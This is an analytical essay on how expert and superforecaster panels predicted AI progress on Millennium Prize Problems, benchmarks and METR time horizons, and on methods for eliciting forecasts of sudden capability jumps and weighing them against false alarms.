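In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports what 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public thought of AI's chances with the other six. The median expert put those chances at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said about 10% or less. For 2040,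 a tenth said at least 95% and another tenth said at most 10%.

Many of the sceptics started from the record of one solution in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25), which gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The panel's medians for 2027 and 2030 are almost the same as these figures, so someone who expected no acceleration and assumed that AI would help with the next solution could have given them.

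The base rate for solving a Millennium Prize Problem depends on when one starts counting. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the LEAP study, thought the count should include the years before the prizes existed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he estimates that the seven problems had been around for about 100 years on average. One solution in 700 problem-years implies a 2% chance that any of the other six would be solved by the end of 2027, and a 12% chance by 2040.

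The sceptics also thought that these problems needed new concepts, whereas AI could only apply known techniques. One mathematician wrote that a gifted pupil can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known methods, but a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several forecasters thought that language models would need an entirely new architecture. Another doubted that developers could train a model to surpass human experts, because training requires problems whose answers a computer can score. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

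The optimists' most concrete evidence was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that the company, working with a team of mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or 18 months. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have smooth solutions or can break down. Optimists also cited the Olympiad gold medals and rapid gains on FrontierMath. They thought mathematics suited AI because people can verify a proof, and that numerical exploration might help with some of the problems.

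The two sides largely used different evidence. Most optimists did not discuss base rates, and most sceptics either left out Hassabis's remark or dismissed what companies say about themselves. Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030, twice the median, mainly because of the remark, and had expected other members to give it more weight. Some of them may never have seen it. Sharing members' reasons and then polling them again might have helped, because some members knew something relevant that others did not.

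### Two solutions in eleven weeks

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations can break down. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account. OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had fallen, so it set its AI agents to work on all the open ones. They solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents started, and it took another 17 hours to write the proof in a computer-checkable form and verify it. Scientific American reported that New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

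On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution to the same problem. That day Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

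These results refute the sceptics' strongest claims about what AI could do. A language model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis without the new architecture that some forecasters had thought essential. Hassabis's timetable was off by only about two months, although a different company solved the problem.

The base rate misled forecasters partly because it doesn't reflect differences in how hard each problem was to finish. According to Quanta Magazine, a 2013 result suggested that a simpler set of fluid equations could break down inside a cylinder, and later work led mathematicians to suspect the same of Navier–Stokes. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) mentions a growing sense in recent years that somebody might soon resolve the problem. A specialist in fluid equations could therefore have justified a much higher forecast than the base rate of one solution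 every 25 years. That explanation works less well for the Riemann hypothesis. It is also hard to say how far ahead of trend either result was, because nobody had a scale for AI's progress on such problems.

### The small print

The answer to LEAP's question is yes only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution has come from AI, or from people who testify that AI substantially assisted them. In the case of assistance, most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that nobody would have been likely to produce it without AI.

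Under the institute's rules, a solution can win a prize only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reported that the institute would not validate OpenAI's solution for at least two years, which means September 2028 or later. The Poincaré conjecture prize came more than seven years after the solution's publication.

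Mayland concluded that a yes by the end of 2027 was almost impossible and gave it a 2% chance. Many other sceptics made the same argument about 2027 and 2030. They applied a stricter test than the question, which requires credible reports of a solution and does not mention the award of a prize.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has come close to providing such a report. In September 2026 it said that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance. But it says that mathematicians face an arduous journey to "rigorous human understanding" of the proof, and it defends the unhurried process. They may need a long time because there are 17 million lines to understand.

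The answer for 2027 could therefore still be no, even though the proofs arrived more than a year before the deadline. AI's ability would be the same either way, but the median forecast of 10% would get a Brier score of 0.01 (almost perfect) if the answer is no and 0.81 (very poor) if it is yes.

The small print also makes the forecasts harder to interpret. A member who said 5% for 2027 may have doubted that AI could solve such a problem, or may have expected a solution but doubted that the institute would confirm it in time. The published medians reflect both kinds of doubt, so they probably understate what the experts thought AI could do.

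### What AI researchers had expected

An AI Impacts survey the year before, in December 2024, had produced a much later date. The 1,580 people who took part had published at leading AI venues (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

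A straight line between LEAP's medians for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about mid-2038. The panel expected the feat about 16 years sooner than the researchers had, although it answered less than a year after them. Part of the difference is probably because AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad between the two surveys. LEAP's question was also easier to satisfy because it counted substantial help.

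Few people made more accurate predictions. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as someone who predicted such a result in July 2025, and notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

### Benchmarks and time horizons

LEAP has also asked about benchmarks, which have fewer problems with small print. On all three of these measures, AI progressed faster than the median expert forecast:

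| Measure | Date of survey | Median expert forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The forecasts failed most clearly on FrontierMath, where AI passed the median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030, and the public's median forecast for that date was 50%. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, expected more than most members. He forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025.

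The result on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, calls for more caution because the set had only 15 hard problems. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them, or 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a commenter on its post pointed out that when the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total.

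The question also counts the best score by any model, which favours lucky results. Suppose four models each have a 20% chance of solving each problem, independently. The chance that at least one of them solves five or more of the 15 problems is 51%, so a score of 33% (five problems) was weak evidence on its own. The 53% that Todd reports would be eight problems, and the chance that any of the four would score that high by luck is less than 2%.

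Panel members knew the best result to date on METR's time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed and almost eight months before the end of the year, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

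Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December requires doubling about every seven months, which was METR's old trend. A faster trend had already replaced it. ryan_greenblatt had estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, which would have given a forecast of about 5.6 hours, assuming that horizons at 80% success grow as fast as those at 50%. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9.

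The experts' longer-range forecast was even more cautious. Their median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030, while the old trend of doubling every seven months would reach it in September 2027. Going from their median of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 implies a doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. That rate is inexact because it combines medians from separate questions, but it is a sharp slowdown at a time when progress was speeding up. Superforecasters gave 2028, much closer to the old trend.

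Todd blames his low forecasts partly on doubt about whether the faster trend after 2024 would last. He often forecast something between that trend and the slower, earlier one, but the faster trend continued. He also didn't appreciate that, on a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes lead a forecaster to underestimate a fast trend, and neither has much to do with sudden jumps.

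The panel has raised its expectations slightly. In the first and eighth surveys, nine months apart, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Across both groups, three quarters of these respondents changed their rating by no more than one level. Both surveys took place before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

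### Who came closest

Todd scored a range of forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did somewhat better. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

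Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Taken together, however, the scenario's measures advanced 70–90% as fast as it described.

Todd's scorecard probably somewhat overstates how cautious forecasters were, because in October he could already mark a forecast for December as too low, but not yet as too high. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. But the scorecard's timing cannot explain the result on FrontierMath, where AI had already beaten the forecast for 2030.

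The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, mostly expected advances too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, marks forecasts by three of them as wrong. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected it to write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce. But the site collects the most publicized predictions and had settled only five by September 2026, so its results don't establish how accurate company leaders are in general.

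Company leaders have seen unreleased models but also have products to sell, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much to believe them. Mayland had this difficulty with Hassabis, whose forecast turned out to be good.

### Whether 10% was a miss

The solution of one Millennium problem is weak evidence about the panel's calibration, but its date is slightly more informative. If the panel's 10% is spread evenly over the 28 months between the survey and the end of 2027, it implies only about a 4% chance of a solution within the first year. AI solved Navier–Stokes in the twelfth month, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in the fifteenth.

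The forecast was therefore probably too low, even if some members were factoring in the institute's two-year wait, but it did not rule the event out. The organisers had asked the right question a year in advance, and the median expert thought that AI would probably succeed by 2040. The main error was in the timing, which was nearly twelve years too late based on the interpolated date of mid-2038.

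FrontierMath is stronger evidence that the panel was too cautious. Its 2026 result was higher than at least three quarters of the experts had expected for 2030, and no outside institution had to confirm it. However, the benchmark misses and the Millennium result are not independent, since faster progress in mathematical reasoning would produce both.

### What the median left out

The median for 2030 does not show that a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an even chance. The quartiles also limit the possible values of the linear pool, which is the average of the experts' probabilities. A quarter of the answers were below 10%, a quarter between 10% and 20%, a quarter between 20% and 50%, and the rest above 50%, so the average must lie between about 20% and 45%. It was at least as high as the median of 20% and could have been more than twice as high.

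LEAP published this minority's forecast and reasons, but the abstract of the main paper gives only the 60% chance by 2040. Someone who read only the abstract would have thought the prospect was distant. The fuller results showed sharp disagreement about the next five years, and in its reasons the minority named a problem and a company that said it was close to solving it. A government could have asked mathematicians who work on fluid equations whether the company's claim was plausible.

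The minority's forecasts were less useful as a warning about 2026 itself. Its members gave high probabilities for 2030, but that does not mean they expected a solution within a year. Mayland's forecasts were well above the median for 2030 but well below it for 2027.

It is also easy to find a prescient minority afterwards, because somebody on a divided panel is usually close to the result. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Such a group is a reliable guide only if the same people keep being right. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the most accurate members and see what they believe about other questions, but this may be hard, judging by the record of one member, Todd. He was more optimistic than the panel's median on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon, and closer to the truth each time. But his forecast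 for a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 was 7%, below the median.

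## Ways of asking about sudden gains, and how well they work

LEAP's organisers asked about the Millennium Prize Problems a year before AI solved one, and they published the minority's forecasts and reasons. People have proposed many other ways to stop panels from missing jumps, including open questions and AI forecasters. Few have been tested fairly, and most can add false alarms, which cost money.

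### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a government planner can prepare for a possible jump for $1 million. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the chance of the jump is higher than the cost of preparing divided by the damage that preparing would prevent. That threshold is 2% if preparing would prevent $50 million of damage, and about 14% if it would prevent $7 million.

These thresholds roughly match the two summaries of the ten-member panel with two dissenters, whose median was 2% and whose average was about 14%.

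Now suppose a panel forecasts 100 separate jumps, and its probabilities are calibrated:

| Panel's probability | Possible jumps | Jumps that happen, on average | Prepare at 2%? | Prepare at 14%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 0.7 | No | No |
| 5% | 20 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

A planner who prepares whenever the forecast chance of a jump reaches 2% spends $30 million, is ready for four jumps and has 26 false alarms. A planner who waits until it reaches 14% spends $10 million, is ready for three jumps and has seven false alarms. If being ready saves $50 million for each jump, the lower threshold nets $170 million and the higher one $140 million. If it saves $7 million, the lower threshold loses $2 million and the higher one gains $11 million.

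A new way of asking might raise forecasts without making them more accurate. If it turned every 1% in the table into 3%, the planner with the 2% threshold would prepare for all 100 jumps. That would cost another $70 million and add only 0.7 jumps to the four, so even at $50 million a jump, the net gain would fall to $135 million. The planner who waits for 14% would be unaffected, so errors in small probabilities matter most to planners with the most to lose.

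Critics rarely account for false alarms. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes the "Forecaster's Dilemma", in which forecasts get outsized attention only when extreme events happen, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis. If critics look only at forecasts that preceded a disaster, organisers have a reason to adopt any method that produces more warnings.

### Letting experts name the surprises

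In an open round, experts describe possible advances in their own words, and the organisers turn some of the answers into questions for the next round. This helps with jumps that the organisers would not have thought to ask about. LEAP has done something similar. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, one of the organisers said they had asked members to list, for example, AI's cognitive limitations, and then used the most common answers to write a forecasting question for the next survey.

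Choosing the most common answers produces a question that many members care about, but it is a poor way to find surprises because it leaves out any advance that only one member has thought of. Organisers could reserve a few places for answers that only one person gave.

The 1964 RAND study is still the best test of an open round. The experts suggested changing genes to correct hereditary defects, and predicted the date well, but they also suggested many advances that never happened. A long list of suggestions does a planner no harm if the panel then gives the unlikely ones suitably low probabilities. The 1964 panels did not do that for fusion power or weather control.

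### Delphi studies that look for disagreement

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970. Its organisers look for the strongest opposing views on a question instead of steering the group towards one answer. Participants rate each proposal separately for desirability, feasibility and importance, and rate how far they trust the claims behind it. In 2009 Martin Steinert proposed an online Delphi that is also designed to draw out a wide range of opinion rather than agreement. Both designs help when some experts foresee a jump but would otherwise give way to the majority, as people often did in experiments on group feedback.

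Neither design aims to produce a single date or probability, so the results are hard to score as forecasts. Their value depends on what readers learn about the experts' disagreement. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. For example, if two dissenters have seen an unpublished result, the others should hear about it and answer again.

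Organisers who look for the best opposing case will find one for almost any jump, however unlikely. A planner who prepared for every jump that someone argued for eloquently would prepare for most of the 100 in the table, so the organisers also need to collect probabilities.

### Publishing every answer

Organisers can protect a minority's forecast more simply by publishing every answer with its reasons. Murphy and colleagues partly do this for LEAP by showing the 10th and 90th percentiles of the experts' middle estimates as well as the quartiles.

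Careful presentation can help people use a panel's answers, though publishing them doesn't guarantee that anyone will read them. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when given the probability that winds would exceed 20 knots, but far more when given the probability that winds would stay below it, although each figure implies the other. A panel should therefore publish the probability of the event that would make a planner act, such as an AI scoring above 90% on a benchmark, beside a chart of all the answers.

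Publishing more answers gives alarmed readers more to choose from, though it doesn't change any forecast. If each of 339 experts has a 1% chance of carelessly entering a probability above 14%, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. A planner should look at how many experts hold an extreme view and why.

### Asking about a jump of a stated size

Organisers can also ask directly about a jump, for example "What is the chance that, by the end of next year, the best AI system will be at least a year ahead of the current trend?" This avoids curve fitting, which can hide an expert's belief in a second, higher outcome. Asking about several deadlines also separates experts who think the jump will come late from those who think it will never come. The closest scored example is LEAP's Millennium question, which specified an event and three deadlines but not the size of a jump.

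A single size is not enough. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), part of a dispute over whether forecasting tournaments can measure extreme risks, gives the reason in a formula. Let Pₓ be the probability of a jump larger than x. The contribution of all jumps larger than K to the expected size is then

K × P_K + ∫ Pₓ dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

A yes-or-no question about K gives only the first term. Suppose two experts both see a 10% chance of a jump of more than one year. The first thinks the probability of exceeding a given size falls with the cube of that size, and the second thinks it falls with the size to the power of 1.5. The first term is 0.1 years for both, but the integral is 0.05 years for the first expert and 0.2 for the second, so the second expects twice as much progress from such jumps. The experts would differ if asked about jumps of more than four years,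 giving probabilities of 0.16% and 1.25%.

Another option is to fix the probability and ask forecasters which achievement matches it. Ajeya Cotra did this for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence. In each of five categories, including video games and mathematics, Cotra named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones. A list of 2% achievements would need about 50 entries to have one expected success, so checking it would take much longer.

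Asking directly about a sudden jump can create false alarms, because naming the jump may make it seem more plausible. Organisers can test for this by giving half the panel a different wording. The difference between the two halves' answers can be very large when the probabilities are small.

### Eliciting small probabilities

A 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000 (Bouchard, 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*).

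Specialists are probably less suggestible, because many have already thought about the numbers, but they disagree widely about small probabilities. In one recent survey of superforecasters and biology specialists, the middle half of the estimates for the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

It isn't clear which format works best. The 2014 review cites an experiment in which people understood forecasts better as probabilities than as frequencies, although earlier research had found the opposite. There is also no record of similar events against which to check the extinction forecasts. A planner with a 2% threshold would have prepared based on the percentage answers but not the "1 in X" answers, so organisers should at least ask both ways before anyone relies on the result.

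### Three futures for 2030

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but laboratories run by people would still produce almost all real scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI would outcompete any software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. According to the original report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability and the slow scenario 28%.

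Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, so respondents who expected AI to stall had no lower option. The options might also have raised everyone's expectations. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that the question asked which scenario matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Murphy added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

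Later evidence favours Murphy's view of how ambitious the slow scenario was. Bouchard later put the chance of its capabilities arriving by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. By November 2026, the best public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's software tasks. These tasks differ from freelance jobs, but eight hours no longer looks far-fetched. The wording could still have influenced the answers, and measuring that effect would have required asking a second version of the question.

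A more serious problem was that the question asked what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why this matters. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert thinks 85% of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20% will. The average share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%, which is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule because the rule penalises the squared error. Under a rule that penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, which also differs from the expert's actual probability of 23%.

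At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake. The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of members to choose "rapid". But a planner with a 14% threshold who read the original version might have mistaken the 23% for a probability and prepared because of it.

The organisers worded the question this way because nobody can objectively score a vague description of the future, but they can score a prediction of how colleagues will later judge it. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends a related method, reciprocal scoring, for topics where feedback is slow. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argued that such questions also help when an expert would call progress rapid whatever happened.

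Rewarding experts for predicting their colleagues' answers is risky when the question is about a jump. An expert who thinks a jump has a 60% chance, but knows the others put it at 2%, gets the highest reward by answering 2%. titotal suggests also asking for each expert's own probability, which would preserve the dissenting view. Even then, a question about the state of AI in 2030 could not distinguish a jump from a fast trend that ended in the same place. Murphy said the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities.

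### If the capability arrived tomorrow

Organisers can make a forecast less dependent on dates by asking a conditional question, such as how much a danger would grow if a certain capability arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that did this. The study asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

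The participants also considered 13 hypothetical AI test results from early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Given that result, the median expert's estimate of the epidemic risk rose fivefold, to 1.5%.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the same figures.

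An expert who estimates the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% given the capability, cannot put the chance of that capability above 20% without contradiction, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The 0.3% estimate therefore relied on the experts' mistaken belief that the capability was unlikely to arrive soon. The 1.5% estimate did not rely on that belief, so a government could use it once o3 had passed the test, without waiting for a new survey.

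Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that the economy might be more likely to do badly after a Democratic election victory only because a bad economy had helped the Democrats win. Similarly, experts may have raised their estimates partly because a high virology score in early 2026 would mean that AI was advancing quickly in general. The study's questions about safeguards are closer to what a government can control. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies and sellers of synthetic DNA also adopted strict safeguards.

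A test score can also be a poor sign of danger. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared forecasts with a trial of whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use AI. The table shows the share who completed all three core tasks, beside the forecasts:

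| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results amount to about five people in the first group and four in the second, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. Even so, the forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners, whereas a similar group of experts had underestimated how well it would do on a virology test. A planner who treated the test score as a warning would have raised the estimated risk fivefold just before a trial found no measurable benefit.

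### Giving more weight to good forecasters

Weighting experts by past accuracy is meant to help when most of a panel wrongly dismisses a jump. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and cited growing evidence that forecasting skill is stable. If so, a good record on ordinary questions helps predict accuracy on other ordinary questions.

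The evidence on AI is mixed. Superforecasters did worse than domain experts on the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament but better than the biologists in the laboratory trial, though the difference in the trial was not statistically significant. Their forecasts were lower than the experts' both times. Low forecasts are more accurate when AI disappoints than when it does surprisingly well, so the two results may reflect general caution more than skill at predicting which will happen.

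When jumps are rare, it takes many questions to find out which experts deserve more weight. Suppose jumps happen 10% of the time, and one expert always says 2% while another always says 14%. The second is closer to the truth, but in 10 independent questions there is a 35% chance that no jump happens, and the record would then favour the first expert by a factor of 3.7. On average, it takes about 39 questions for the record to favour the better expert by 20 to 1. A weighting scheme based on fewer questions could easily give little or no weight to the people who expect jumps. It could also favour someone who had predicted one jump by luck, and so produce more false alarms afterwards.

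### Asking again

Frequent surveys mainly help with advances whose timing experts got wrong. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators continually and agreeing beforehand on what should trigger a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

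After the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters again about the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers became much narrower. But the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some of the agreement may have come from social pressure. Organisers can separate the two effects by showing people the new evidence first, collecting their answers, and only then sharing the group's forecasts.

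Repeating a survey cannot reveal a jump that nobody foresees, but it can help a government react sooner. It also raises the risk of false alarms. If a monthly survey has a 5% chance of crossing a planner's threshold by accident, and the errors are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Waiting for two high results in a row would remove most false alarms but would delay a real alarm by a month.

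### AI forecasters

AI systems could make many of these methods cheaper. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system can answer the same question every day, or consider hundreds of possible jumps, more than a human panel would have time for.

In 2026 AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the most recent human forecasts were from 2024. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points a question. That margin could easily be due to chance, and it was down from 20 points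 a year earlier.

These contests provide little evidence about jumps. The Metaculus questions all had answers within months. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench includes few of the novel problems that decision-makers bring to forecasters, and does include questions that sports statistics help to answer, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the two kinds of question do differ. AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote.

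*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) provides a closer test of rare events, using simulated worlds that can be replayed to find out how likely each event really was. The rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the average forecasts of the 24 AI models ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less, but none beat a rule that always answered 5%, though that rule had the advantage of being chosen for a set of rare events. If a planner prepared for 1,000 such events because the models put them above 2%, only about 15 would happen.

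Forecasts about AI have been too low. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Lowering all forecasts about AI to correct the bias on rare events would have made that forecast worse.
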